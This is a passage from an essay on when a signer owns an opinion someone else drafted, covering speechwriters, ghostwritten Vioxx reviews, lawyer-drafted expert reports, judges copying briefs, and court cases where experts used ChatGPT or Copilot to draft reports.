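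An expert may hand over only the phrasing. Perlman also wrote speeches on economics for Marina Whitman, the chief economist of General Motors, although he was not an economist. Friends on the company's economics staff gave him quick lessons, and he advised other writers to have somebody they could call to check the content. This was fine as long as Whitman used her own training to judge the result. An audience of economists would have felt cheated if a linguist and his friends had decided her view of the economy.

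### Adopting a line without believing it

The Swedish prime minister's writer said that his employer believed every word. Much political speech doesn't meet that standard and doesn't need to. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen explained why by distinguishing belief from acceptance. To believe something is, roughly, to be disposed to feel that it is true when you consider it. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when you decide what to do or say, whether or not it feels true. Unlike belief, acceptance is something you can choose.

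Lackey gives the example of someone who accepts that smoking is safe but may not believe it. This person says that smoking is safe, acts accordingly and defends the claim, perhaps because a company's finances depend on it.

Government relies on acceptance, though her example makes it look disreputable. Suppose a transport minister argues in cabinet against a new bridge toll, loses, and then announces that the toll is the right policy. She has accepted that claim without believing it. Despite her private doubts, the public still learns what it mostly needs from such an announcement: what the government will do, whom to question about it and whom to vote out if it fails.

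Acceptance is enough when politicians announce a policy, but not when they report how things are. They do both, sometimes in the same sentence. When Obama denied that he had ordered surveillance, he was reporting a fact, and listeners wanted to know whether he took it to be true. His denial would have been worthless if he had merely adopted it as the most convenient position.

The engineer's letter reports what she judges to be true, and the road authority will rely on that judgment when it sends the truck out. If she has merely accepted that the bridge is safe, without judging it so herself, because that is the draft's conclusion and the letter is due at five, her words "in my opinion" are misleading even if the bridge is safe.

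Experts do accept some things without needing any feeling about them. An engineer usually accepts that the steel is of the grade marked on the drawings, which causes no trouble if her letter lists it as an assumption. She could even report her conclusion as something accepted. If her firm treats every rating above 1.2 from a certain system as a pass, she can write that the bridge passes under the firm's procedure. The authority will then know that the conclusion is the result of a policy, and can ask who designed the policy and on what evidence.

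### Books, memoirs and the Vioxx papers

*Profiles in Courage*, a set of studies of American senators, came out under Kennedy's name and won the Pulitzer Prize for biography in 1957. Critics suspected that Sorensen had written it, and half a century later he acknowledged in his memoirs that he had drafted most of the chapters. The book did not mislead readers who wanted to know which senators Kennedy admired, but Bormann's complaint applies directly to the prize committee, because a literary prize rewards ability.

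Ghostwritten memoirs are usually an easier case. If a footballer talks to a ghostwriter for forty hours, the reader gets the footballer's memories in someone else's prose. The footballer knows the material better than the writer does and would notice an invented childhood story. A named author who knows less than the writer is less able to catch mistakes, and may not even do the checking. Replying to a commenter on Language Log's *Academic ghostwriting* (2010), the linguist running the discussion agreed that named authors must take responsibility for ghostwritten publications, but added that these authors generally have assistants to do the vetting.

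Medicine provides the worst examples. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Lawsuits then made the company's internal documents public, and in 2008 the physician Joseph Ross and three colleagues described them in the medical journal *JAMA*. Merck employees had drafted reports of clinical trials, sometimes with help from medical publishing companies, and then recruited academics as authors, often listing them first. One draft, about a trial of Vioxx for Alzheimer's disease, listed its lead author as "External author?".

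Merck's marketing staff planned the review articles, which sum up the evidence for practising doctors. The staff hired companies to ghostwrite the articles and offered academics a fee to put their names to them, often as sole author. Only half of 72 such reviews disclosed that Merck had sponsored the article or paid the author. Ross and several of his colleagues had worked as consultants for people suing Merck. The company disputed their conclusion that the academics had done little of the real work, but acknowledged that it sometimes hired outside writers to draft research reports.

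Even if some of these academics read their drafts carefully and believed them, as Merck claimed, the arrangement would still have misled readers about whose judgement they were getting. People with a drug to sell had chosen the topic and drafted the verdict before they chose the professor. A doctor who saw the professor's name on the review would have assumed that the professor had surveyed the evidence, decided what mattered and reached the verdict. The professor only had to not object, and the company could choose professors who wouldn't.

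The academics did not already hold the view in the drafts, so the speechwriters' defence does not apply. Nor is it enough that the academics accepted the view, because a position that a professor adopted for a fee does not help a doctor decide whether to prescribe Vioxx. Journals have rules about who may be named as an author, and courts face a similar problem when a lawyer writes the report that an expert signs.

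An AI assistant normally has no drug to sell, so the comparison with the Vioxx reviews is too harsh for many drafts. But in both cases the verdict comes first, and a qualified person is then needed to sign it.

### When an AI draft is like a speech

The speechwriter model fits an AI draft best when the expert has reached her opinion before she asks for any text. Suppose the bridge engineer works out the rating herself, then gives the assistant her figures and her conclusion that the bridge can carry the truck. The assistant turns them into a clear letter, as a good speechwriter turns a long conversation with a prime minister into a speech. The opinion is as much hers as if she had typed the letter herself.

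She also has to check the draft against what she told the assistant. Suppose the draft includes a new sentence, "The bearings are in good condition." Such a sentence belongs in this kind of letter, but she never looked at the bearings. A president can let a speechwriter add a flourish, and can dismiss a spokesperson's improvised detail as more specific than anything the president intended. But in an expert's letter, a small addition like this can be a separate professional opinion. She must either inspect the record on the bearings and make the claim her own, or delete the sentence.

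The reader's expectations also matter. A road authority is unlikely to care who arranged the paragraphs, any more than voters care who gave Kennedy's speeches their rhythm. It would care if the wording were part of what it had asked for, as it is when an examiner sets a student an essay. The engineer must also be prepared to answer every question about the letter herself, because she has no writer or spokesperson to blame.

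Of the four engineers who might have signed the bridge letter, only the one who used the assistant to polish her text had a speechwriter in this sense. The engineer who recalculated the assistant's result also owns her opinion, but she formed it by checking a conclusion the assistant had already reached. The two who read or skimmed the draft and signed it had no position of their own for the assistant to express. They were more like the professors Merck recruited, though nobody had paid them to agree.

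## The expert report written by a lawyer and the judgment copied from a brief

Like Merck's marketing staff, a lawyer preparing for trial usually knows what conclusion she wants before she finds a qualified person to sign it. Courts therefore had to decide who owns an opinion someone else drafted long before AI assistants could draft one. In US federal cases, *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires most hired expert witnesses to give the other side a written report "prepared and signed by the witness". The report must contain all the opinions the expert will express, the reasons for them, and the facts or data the expert considered.

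In its note, the committee behind this 1993 requirement allowed lawyers to help experts write their reports, and said that some witnesses, such as car mechanics, may need that help. A mechanic who knows exactly why the brakes failed may not know how to lay out a legal report, and a lawyer can lay it out without supplying the opinion. The hard cases are those in which the lawyer seems to have supplied the opinion too.

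### Where help becomes ghostwriting

In *Trigon Insurance v. United States* (2001), Judge Payne reviewed how earlier courts had treated expert reports that lawyers helped write. In one case, lawyers had expanded parts of an expert's report with his permission, and the court allowed it because nothing suggested that they had dominated him. In another, the expert admitted that lawyers had prepared his disclosure, but he had written the nine opinion reports and the work papers attached to it, so the court allowed that report too. A third court rejected a report because it closely resembled one that a different expert had signed in an unrelated case, with help from the same lawyers. The expert whose report was rejected had also given evasive answers about who wrote it.

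The court in a fourth case, Manning v. Crockett, said most clearly that preparing a report means more than "perusing a report drafted by someone else and signing one's name". A lawyer may not write the whole opinion and then invite an expert who made no substantive contribution beforehand to adopt it.

This rule is stricter in one respect than the five conditions for owning an opinion. Suppose a lawyer hands a finished opinion to an engineer, who redoes every calculation and would have rejected the draft if it had been wrong. She owns the opinion, but her report could still break the rule, because she contributed nothing before the lawyer wrote it. There is a decent case for the stricter rule, because lawyers can keep looking until they find an expert who agrees with them, and because a court can establish who wrote first more easily than how hard somebody checked.

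Trigon, a health insurer suing the government for a tax refund, accused it of letting a consulting firm, Analysis Group/Economics, ghostwrite its experts' reports. The firm was paying the experts' fees. Many of their drafts and messages had disappeared. Computer specialists recovered hundreds of messages, but very few between the firm and an expert named Feldstein, and none of his drafts. In one surviving fragment, Feldstein sent the firm some rough points and added, "Feel free to totally change it in any way you think best." In another, the firm told him in capital letters not to work on the end of his report yet, because the firm was working on it.

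Payne wrote that these messages raised serious doubts about whether Feldstein's opinions were his own, but he did not find that anyone had ghostwritten the reports. Trigon had to show that the firm had provided the substance of the opinions as well as editorial help, and it had not yet done so. Because the missing drafts might have proved this about Feldstein's opinions, Payne said he would hold their absence against the government when he weighed Feldstein's testimony. He also barred the firm from any further part in developing or presenting the expert testimony.

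He wanted the drafts because they show how an opinion developed and who influenced it. An opponent today would have more trouble getting them, because the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure now protect draft reports and messages between an expert and the lawyers, except messages about the expert's pay or about facts or assumptions that the lawyers supplied. Opponents must often work from the finished report and the expert's answers to questions.

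### The expert who could not explain "obvious"

Those two sources were enough for the federal district court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Numatics, Inc. v. Balluff, Inc.*, a 2014 dispute over a patent for an electrical system that controls valves. The defendants hired Michael Justice, an industrial networking expert, to show that the patent was invalid because its claims were obvious. Justice conceded under questioning that one of the defendants' lawyers had drafted his report. He had spent about eight hours going through it with the lawyers and had corrected some passages, but he called his changes "fairly minor". The report ran to 64 pages, and he said he would have condensed it to five.

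His answers about the content did more damage. The report stated repeatedly that claims in the patent were obvious, yet Justice could not say what obviousness involves in patent law. An expert may testify to the technical facts and leave that legal conclusion to the court, but he had signed a report that stated it. The report also listed twelve deposition transcripts he had supposedly reviewed. He could not say for certain that he had read everything on the list, and he had spent two or three hours on 2,600 pages of transcripts.

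The judge, David Lawson, then compared the report with a document the same lawyers had filed earlier. One section matched it almost word for word, including the punctuation. The lawyers had written that "Balluff understands" a product was on sale by a certain date, and in the report this became "I understand". Lawson called Justice a "highly qualified puppet", a phrase from another ruling, and excluded his testimony.

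Lawson accepted that Justice might have been competent to give his own opinion, but objected that an expert who merely speaks for a lawyer adds nothing to what the lawyer can already argue.

### Judges who copy the winning side

Judges also sign text that lawyers wrote. At the end of a trial, each side often gives the judge a written argument, and a judge who agrees with one may copy much of it into the judgment. Appeal courts tolerate this more than ghostwritten expert reports. The two jobs do differ, because an expert should contribute knowledge the lawyers lack, while a judge has to decide between positions the lawyers have already set out, one of which may simply be right.

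The US Supreme Court considered this practice in Anderson v. Bessemer City (1985). Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher, had sued the city for hiring a man instead of her as recreation director. The trial judge explained in a short memorandum why she had won, asked her lawyer to draft detailed findings, and let the city object to the draft. The findings he issued differed considerably from her lawyer's draft. The Supreme Court criticized judges who copy a winner's findings word for word, but it held that even copied findings are the court's own and that an appeal court may overturn them only if they are clearly wrong. It noted that this judge had supplied the framework for the draft.

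An English judge, Simon Brown, wrote much less of his own judgment when he ruled against a father and son named Crinion in a dispute with the trading firm IG Markets. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2013), he took the Word file of the closing argument by IG Markets' barrister and "tweaked it". The Crinions showed on appeal that 94 per cent of the judgment came from that argument. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2013) noted that he also kept the argument's overall structure.

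The Court of Appeal called this "thoroughly bad practice", but the Crinions still lost. The Irish Times, in *Dublin father and son lose London appeal over share dealing losses*, reported their lawyers' argument that the impression a judgment gives is what matters, because nobody can know whether the judge has really considered the case. Lord Justice Underhill rejected the claim that Brown had failed to assess the case independently. According to New Law Journal's *IG Markets Ltd v Crinion and another* (2013), the ruling lets a judge make extensive use of one side's text, with acknowledgement, even for the reasoning that decides the case. But the judge must make clear that he or she has fully considered the opposing arguments and exercised independent judgement.

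### The Canadian test

The Supreme Court of Canada, in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Center et al* (2013), set out a test for when a judge has failed to do this. A boy had suffered permanent brain damage after his mother's uterus ruptured before his birth. The trial judge, Justice Groves, held three doctors, a nurse and the hospital liable and awarded $4 million. He had copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs from the plaintiffs' closing argument without saying so. As York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) recounts, two of the three judges on the first appeal took the copying as cogent evidence that he had not decided the case independently, and ordered a new trial. The third judge found the copying troubling, but not enough to overturn the judgment.

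The Supreme Court agreed with the third judge. It treated the copying as a complaint about the fairness of the process, not the correctness of the result. Courts presume that a judge acted with integrity and impartiality, and anyone who challenges a judgment for copying has to rebut that presumption. Copying alone does not rebut it, even if the copying is extensive and the judge hides the source. A court sets the judgment aside only if a reasonable person who knew all the relevant circumstances would think that the judge had not really considered the evidence and the issues, and had not decided the case impartially and independently.

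Groves passed this test because, in the other 47 paragraphs, he rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments, discussed several issues, stated his final conclusions in his own words, and awarded a different sum from the one they had asked for.

A judgment's omissions can be evidence against the judge. Legal Futures' *Tribunal "copied most of ruling" from one side's submissions* reports an English appeal over a ruling that the losing side estimated was about 90 per cent copied. Mr Justice Bourne said the real problem was that so much of the ruling used one side's material and, "above all", that it never referred to the other side's case. On this approach, the percentage matters less than whether the judge answered the loser's arguments. A reasonable person might also lose confidence in a judge who copied a passage about a witness who never testified, or who left in a phrase such as "we respectfully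 submit".

After upholding the process in Cojocaru, the Supreme Court examined the findings and dismissed the claims against four of the five defendants. For example, Groves had blamed the nurse for responding too slowly, but her alleged slowness had not caused the damage, because nobody could have delivered the boy in time to prevent it. Only one doctor remained liable, because she had not made the risk of a rupture clear enough to the mother.

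A judge can therefore pass the Canadian test and still be badly wrong about most of the defendants. Openness to rejection is a more demanding standard. If Groves took his reasoning about the nurse from the plaintiffs' text, he did not meet it on this issue, although he had rejected other things they said. The law can presume in a judge's favour partly because a higher court can correct such mistakes, whereas the road authority has no comparable way to get an engineer's letter corrected before the truck crosses.

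### Law clerks and AI assistants

Judges also rely on drafts by their own staff. In *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, Re (2024) notes that law clerks ghostwrite the vast majority of US judicial opinions, and likens the judge to a master painter who directs apprentices and signs the canvas. He describes many judicial texts as "ratified rationalizations", meaning justifications that someone else writes and the judge then endorses.

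If a judge can own an opinion that a clerk drafted, she could presumably own one that an AI assistant drafted. Re cites Lord Justice Colin Birss, an English appeal judge, who asked ChatGPT to summarize an area of law and put the paragraph it produced in a judgment. Birss said he knew the answer because he had been about to write such a paragraph himself. Like the first bridge engineer, he used an AI assistant to express a view he already held.

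One argument against the comparison is that a clerk can raise a doubt nobody asked for. In *The tool followed my instructions*, Schlegel, a judge, describes an AI tool that drafts neutral case memos for him. He had told it not to recommend a result, and its work looked like a serious research attorney's. Then his law clerk walked into his office and began giving an opinion on the matter. But this contrast is partly due to the instructions, since a judge could also tell an AI system to look for the weakest point in her reasoning.

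Another argument is that AI systems are unstable. According to Harvard Law School's account of a panel discussion, Carissa Chen put 100 questions of legal interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. She found that the answers changed over time and that an irrelevant remark, such as that red is the best colour, could alter them. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge on the panel, had used ChatGPT to explore whether "landscaping" covers an in-ground trampoline, but he thought judges should not ask it the exact question they have to decide. He responded to the problem of invented facts and citations by saying that lawyers make things up too, "only intentionally". Newer models may be steadier than those Chen tested. Even if they are not, a judge should check a draft more closely when the drafter is unreliable, and a judge who has checked it properly can own the result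 whoever wrote it.

In Reason's *Why AI Isn't Like a Law Clerk*, the law professor Orin Kerr answers a colleague who asked why a scholar may not use AI as a judge uses a clerk. Kerr argues that a ruling is an exercise of government power and binds people because authorized judges issued it in the proper form, so it hardly matters which of three judges signed it or whether a clerk wrote every word. But a scholar who signs an article is saying "this is my view". Kerr compares a scholar who publishes AI text to a saxophonist who stands up for a solo and plays a John Coltrane recording from a phone.

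By this reasoning, the clerk comparison does little to excuse the bridge engineer, because "in my opinion" commits her as a scholar's signature does. It may not fully excuse judges either. Re observes that people often grant a ruling full legitimacy only if the court itself has justified it. Kerr's formalities explain why the losing side must obey a ruling, but they give that side no reason to think anybody weighed its arguments.

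Two US federal judges withdrew rulings in 2025 after their staff had used AI to prepare them. An intern working for Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for research, and a law clerk to Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity to help draft an order. The rulings contained serious errors, including invented quotations. Both judges told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that the drafts had gone out before their chambers' usual review. When staff use AI, a judge may think she is checking a trusted clerk's research when she is checking a chatbot's. She needs to know which it is to decide how much to verify.

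### Evidence about a mind nobody can inspect

In all these disputes, courts rely mostly on four kinds of evidence and seldom try to establish directly what the signer thought. The four kinds correspond roughly to the conditions for owning an opinion.

| Evidence | Example | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Anderson's judge gave his reasons before her lawyer drafted the findings | Basis |
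| Editing | Justice made only "fairly minor" changes to 64 pages | Openness to rejection |
| Answers under questioning | Justice could not explain obviousness | Grasp and answerability |
| Independent selection | Groves rejected some of the plaintiffs' arguments and changed the award | Openness to rejection |

The table leaves out belief because a signer's word that she believes the opinion proves little. The expert who had written nine reports of his own also testified that the opinions were his. Payne thought this testimony was credible because of the work papers, and that a court could refuse to believe such testimony if no other evidence supported it. Answerability also differs between experts and judges. An expert has to defend the report in person, but a judge doesn't take questions, so a party who objects to the reasons has to appeal.

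None of this evidence is conclusive. An expert may change very little because the draft was good, and someone who formed a view first may still abandon it as soon as the draft disagrees. Courts therefore weigh the pieces of evidence together. Justice's light editing would have looked better if he could have explained the parts he left unchanged.

AI drafts make independent selection much harder to recognize. Groves's departures from the plaintiffs' argument were good evidence that he had thought for himself, because the plaintiffs' lawyers were unlikely to argue against their own clients. But an AI assistant can set out both sides, reject two of the winner's weaker points and reduce the damages before the judge has read any of the evidence. There may also be no earlier filing to compare with the result, whereas there was one in Justice's case. A judge could still show independence with a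 dated note of her provisional view, written before she opened the draft. Expert witnesses also have to answer questions under oath, and US lawyers have begun asking them about reports that an AI assistant helped to write.

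## The engineer who asked ChatGPT for a report clearing his client

Lawyers put such questions to an engineer in a Houston case that went to a jury in August 2026. On 24 January 2020, propylene, a flammable gas, leaked from a hose at the Watson Grinding factory and ignited when a worker switched on a light. The explosion killed three people and damaged or destroyed hundreds of homes. According to ABC13 Houston's *Jury awards Watson Grinding explosion survivors more than $61 million* (2026), the plant's gas detection system failed to warn the workers, and the industrial company 3M was responsible for inspecting that system. Survivors sued 3M, alleging that it had not done the inspections properly, and 3M blamed Watson Grinding.

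3M hired the engineer to write an independent report. Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* gives its length as 30 pages and his fee as $475 an hour, or $90,000 in all, which comes to about 190 hours. Before the trial, a lawyer for the survivors noticed a five-page document called a "citation overlay" that looked like the work of an AI system. The engineer's deposition, his questioning under oath, stopped for three hours while he collected his ChatGPT logs. He came back with 350 pages of conversations. (The case was in a Texas state court, so the federal rule that protects experts' drafts did not apply.)

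Koebler (2026), in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*, quotes the engineer asking ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report defending the standard of care at 3M" and to "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding". In the same request, he asked it to show that his background suited him to give this opinion, according to Irish Legal News' *US: Expert witness' exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use*.

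Accounts differ on how much of the report ChatGPT wrote. The survivors' lawyers put it at more than 80 per cent, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Irish Legal News gives 85 to 90 per cent, and Koebler writes only of "significant portions". 3M tried to disqualify its own expert, and the survivors' lawyers then called him themselves, an unusual step. Irish Legal News reports that he admitted on the stand that ChatGPT had created most of the report, but stood by his credentials.

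On 10 August the jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors. It found 3M 30 per cent responsible, according to a law firm's press release, Arnold & Itkin's *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). It is hard to know how much the engineer's prompts affected the verdict. Another jury in the same county had awarded survivors $118 million the previous November. However, *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reported that in May 2026 a third jury decided Watson Grinding's negligence alone had caused the explosion. An honest expert could therefore have reached the engineer's answer of 0 per cent, so the objection to his report has to be about how he reached it.

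### Writing to order

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1645* (2026) describes the report as evidence "substantially drafted toward a requested conclusion" by an AI system. That description includes two faults, that a machine drafted the reasoning and that the engineer specified the conclusion before there was any reasoning to support it.

Either fault can occur without the other. The second bridge engineer owned her opinion although the assistant had drafted her letter, because she redid the calculation herself. Another engineer might write all 30 pages himself without AI, but have decided on the day 3M hired him that its share would be zero. He would have explained away even records showing that 3M never tested a single sensor, so his opinion was never open to rejection, and the reasons in his report are not why he holds it.

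An expert whose conclusion was fixed in advance therefore doesn't own the opinion, whoever writes the report. An expert who has a machine draft the report can still own the opinion if he does the work that makes the reasons his own. But machine drafting does make it easier to argue for a fixed conclusion. An engineer who has to build a bad argument himself may notice while writing it that it doesn't hold, and he loses that chance if an assistant writes it for him.

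Hired experts don't always write to order, even when the client wants a particular answer, as 3M did when it was paying $90,000. A client can influence which opinion reaches the court without influencing what any expert thinks. Suppose a lawyer shows the records to ten engineers. Seven conclude that 3M bears some of the fault, three conclude that it bears none, and the lawyer hires one of the three. The court hears an unrepresentative opinion, but it may still be entirely the expert's own, because he would have sided with the seven if the records had been worse for 3M. The greater concern is an expert who would have given the same answer whatever was in the records.

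These two experts look alike to an outsider. An expert who tells a client that it was at fault will often do so by phone, before writing anything, and the client will then find another expert. As a result, courts usually don't see the best evidence of an expert's independence.

A second reply is that the engineer might have studied the explosion for weeks, concluded that 3M was blameless, and only then asked ChatGPT to write up his view. The first bridge engineer also gave the assistant her conclusion and had it polish her text, but she included her calculation. "Show how" is a request for reasons, and someone who already has them would normally supply them. The wording therefore counts against the engineer, but not conclusively, because he could have supplied his reasons elsewhere in the 350 pages of conversation.

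### An answer that carries no information

The wording of the prompt also limited what the engineer could learn from the reply. An assistant that follows an instruction to clear 3M will do so whether or not 3M was at fault. A pathologist who defers to a reliable diagnostic system takes her opinion from it too, but that system has analyzed the slides and could have produced a different diagnosis.

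The standard way to measure the strength of a piece of evidence is to divide how likely it would be if the claim were true by how likely it would be if the claim were false. Here the evidence is a draft that clears 3M. If the assistant does as it is told, the result is

1 / 1 = 1

and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds exactly where they were. Suppose instead that the engineer had asked an open question, and that the assistant would clear a blameless company 80 per cent of the time and a partly responsible one 20 per cent of the time (both figures are invented). The ratio would be

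0.8 / 0.2 = 4

and an engineer who began at even odds could now be 80 per cent confident that 3M was blameless.

So even if the engineer had been right to trust ChatGPT completely on gas detectors, he would have learned nothing about 3M's share of the blame from the draft's figure of zero. He had typed in that figure, which was 3M's position in the lawsuit, and ChatGPT returned it with reasons attached. It would be too generous to say the draft relayed ChatGPT's opinion, because nobody had asked for it.

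A draft written to clear 3M may still contain a good argument, and an engineer who checks it can learn from it. But he also has to look for what the draft leaves out, for instance by asking the assistant for the best case against 3M and checking that just as carefully.

### The engineer and the five conditions

The engineer may well have believed that 3M was blameless. His fee gave him a motive to say so, but people paid to argue for something often come to believe it. A log of what he typed is poor evidence of whether he did.

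Basis is more doubtful. If he held the view before he asked for the draft, the draft's reasons cannot have first convinced him. They could have become his reasons later, as with the borrowed opinions discussed earlier, but only if he reworked them and would have changed his mind if they had failed. Irish Legal News reports that large parts of the finished report were identical to ChatGPT's first draft. One would expect that if he did no reworking, but also if he checked a good draft and found little to change.

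Plagiarism Today reports that the engineer uploaded photographs of gas detection equipment and asked ChatGPT, "what am I looking at?" This is the most awkward evidence about whether he understood his own opinion, since the central question about 3M was whether that kind of equipment had been properly maintained. Still, an engineer who understands very well how such detectors work might ask a colleague to identify an unfamiliar model. A lawyer could test his understanding better by changing the facts and seeing whether he could reason his way to an answer. The lawyer could ask, for example, whether 3M would still bear no responsibility if its technician had found a dead sensor and told nobody.

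The prompts count most against the engineer on whether he was open to rejecting the conclusion. His instructions included the conclusion, so it is difficult to see how any mistake in a draft could have been serious enough to make him abandon it. He could still have refused to sign if the argument had come out badly, but there is no record of whether he would have.

He was answerable in the minimal sense that he testified, though his opponents called him. He stood by his credentials, but they are evidence only that he could have formed an opinion on the explosion, not that he did. An expert who owns the figure of 0 per cent must be able to defend it.

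A chat log also leaves out the work an expert does away from the keyboard. The engineer's bill comes to about 190 hours at his hourly rate, and the 350 pages could account for most of those hours or very few. If he spent the rest going through inspection records and has notes to prove it, the case against him is considerably weaker. Logs may also become less revealing. Will Moye, a lawyer for the survivors, told 404 Media, which published Koebler's report, that prompts can be subpoenaed, and experts who know this will presumably word them more carefully. An engineer could type "assess 3M's responsibility impartially" and keep asking until he gets zero, and he would have settled on his conclusion in advance just as firmly as one who asked for it outright.

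### The splitting maul

A federal court in New York had dealt with the opposite order of events a year earlier. Joseph Ferlito bought a splitting maul, a heavy axe for logs, from Harbor Freight Tools and was injured when its head came off. The company blamed misuse and pointed to a crack in the handle. According to Midpage's *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools USA, Inc* (2025), Ferlito's expert had decades of experience in product design and engineering management but no engineering degree. He thought the adhesive holding the head to the handle was too weak. According to Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design*, he proposed drilling a small hole through the head and handle and inserting a pin.

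In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools*, an expert witness finished his report and then asked ChatGPT for the best way to attach a hammer head to a handle. Its answer agreed with his, and he said he was "quite amazed". Harbor Freight argued that this was one reason to exclude him. Judge Brown (2025) declined to exclude him, finding no sign that he had used ChatGPT to give the report false authority or that the query made his testimony less reliable.

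The Houston engineer knew what he wanted ChatGPT to conclude before he asked, and so, in a sense, did Ferlito's expert. But Ferlito's expert already had his reasons, so his opinion about the pin would have been the same without ChatGPT. The judge relied on the expert's own account of the order of events, but the dates on the report and the chat could confirm it.

ChatGPT's agreement was weak support for the expert's opinion. Pinning a tool's head to its handle is a common idea, so ChatGPT might well have suggested it without knowing anything about this maul. The query would have been more useful if the expert had described the maul's design and asked what could go wrong with it. It would also help to know what he would have done if ChatGPT had recommended glue. If he had ignored the answer without looking at its reasons, he would have been consulting ChatGPT for comfort. If he had examined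 the reasons and changed his report where they were good, the final opinion would still have been his, even though ChatGPT had influenced it.

### Reports that took longer to read than to write

Other experts have had trouble with AI, although nobody accused them of choosing the answer first. *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026), a review of such rulings on the legal blog Drug & Device Law, describes a 2023 ruling in the Celsius Network bankruptcy. An expert had instructed AI to write his report, and it produced 172 pages within 72 hours. He estimated that a person would have needed more than 1,000 hours to write something as thorough, and it took him longer to read the report than to generate it. He had not looked at the material behind any of the cited sources and did not know what his team had done to review it. The report contained duplicated paragraphs and factual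 mistakes, and the court excluded it.

In Matter of Weber, a dispute over a trust, a New York court rejected damages figures that a witness had calculated with Microsoft's Copilot. He could not remember what he had typed, name the sources Copilot had used or explain how it reached its answer. The court ran a calculation through Copilot and got three different answers, none of which matched his. When the court asked Copilot whether its figures were reliable enough for use in court, it replied that experts should check them first.

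These cases show that experts can fail to own the opinions in a machine-drafted report if they do nothing with the draft except sign it. The blog Drug & Device Law goes further, arguing that opinions in AI-generated reports are no longer the experts' own, so courts should not admit such reports unless somebody can validate how the AI system works. It says this is doubtful for most large language models.

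That rule is too strict, because the second bridge engineer doesn't need to know how the assistant works. Her own calculation would be just as good wherever the draft had come from. Validating the system matters when the expert's opinion depends on its output, as it did in Weber. An article from AICPA & CIMA, an accountants' organization, more sensibly compares AI to junior staff. Forensic accountants, who investigate finances for legal disputes, often rely on colleagues' work, but the one who testifies has to verify it, understand how it enters the calculations, and hold the resulting opinion as their own.

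### What a false citation proves

The US rulings that have attracted the most attention are about invented references. In Kohls v. Ellison (2025), Minnesota was defending its law against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Its expert, a professor who studies AI and misinformation, submitted a declaration with AI-generated citations that referred to two academic articles that do not exist and named the wrong authors for a third. The court excluded his whole declaration and would not let the state file a corrected one.

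AlterNet's *Misinformation expert used AI to draft testimony containing misinformation about AI* reports that the professor argued in a filing that academics and students widely use ChatGPT for research and drafting. The court's complaint, however, was that he had not checked the result. He normally ran the references in his academic papers through validation software, but did not do so for a document he signed under penalty of perjury.

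An expert cannot have read an article that does not exist, so it cannot be why he believes anything. He also did not check the reference list in a way that could have led him to reject it, since a minute's search would have exposed the problem. But this does not show where his opinion came from. A professor who has studied deepfakes for years may have excellent reasons for thinking them dangerous and still let an assistant fill in the footnotes. The judge wrote of an expert who had given up his "independent judgment and critical thinking skills" in favour of AI's answers. That is a fair description of how he handled the references, but two missing articles cannot prove that it also applies to his views on deepfakes.

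In Concord Music Group v. Anthropic (2025), a declaration for the AI company Anthropic cited a real article under a nonexistent title and the names of people who had never worked together. A person had found the article through a Google search and linked to it correctly, but Anthropic's AI assistant Claude got the title and authors wrong while formatting the reference. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) recounts that the court called this "a plain and simple AI hallucination" and struck out the paragraph. The court also counted the mistake against the credibility of the rest of the declaration, but did not think the expert had handed over her judgement to Claude.

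Striking out one paragraph suits the idea of ownership better than excluding everything, because an expert can own some claims in a report and not others. The practical argument for the harsher ruling is that a court can't verify every step in an expert's reasoning, and someone who skipped the easiest check may well have skipped harder ones. This inference is weaker when, as in Concord, a tool introduced the error at the last stage. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* reports that a federal judge disposed of an army nurse's claim that a company had sold supplements tainted with amphetamines, after concluding that a key expert had destroyed his credibility with false citations from a bot. The citations were no evidence of what was in the supplements, or of whether the expert sincerely thought they were tainted.

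Accurate references are even weaker evidence that the expert owns the opinion. An assistant that looks up every source before citing it could write a whole report with no invented references, and the expert who signs it might still have no opinion on the subject. Experts also signed reports like this before they had AI. In Shoraka v. Bank of America (2023), which Drug & Device Law also mentions, a court excluded a report that consisted almost entirely of passages the expert had pasted from websites.

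The judge in Kohls wrote that lawyers may have to ask their expert witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified what it produced. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* suggests that this may change the custom of relying on an expert's work without much checking. Asking only whether the expert used AI would flag Ferlito's expert and miss the engineer who writes a foregone conclusion without AI. Asking what the expert verified is more useful, but an engineer could verify every sentence of a one-sided report. To find out whose opinion it is, a lawyer should also ask what finding would have changed the report and whether the expert looked for it.

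## The social worker's report with the assistant's comments left in

Lawyers in the Houston explosion case needed the engineer's chat logs to learn what he had asked ChatGPT to write. In Cornwall Council v M, which an English family court heard in September 2026, the expert's own reports contained similar evidence.

The council had applied for care orders for three children. A judge had already found that the parents had physically abused two of them and an older sibling over a long period. The father wanted relatives abroad to bring the children up. An independent social worker, instructed as an expert, wrote five assessments of the parents and of relatives who might care for the children. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) explains that instructing such an expert takes time and money. But courts usually give the expert's conclusions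 considerable weight compared with those of the council's social workers and of Cafcass, the service that advises family courts on children's welfare.

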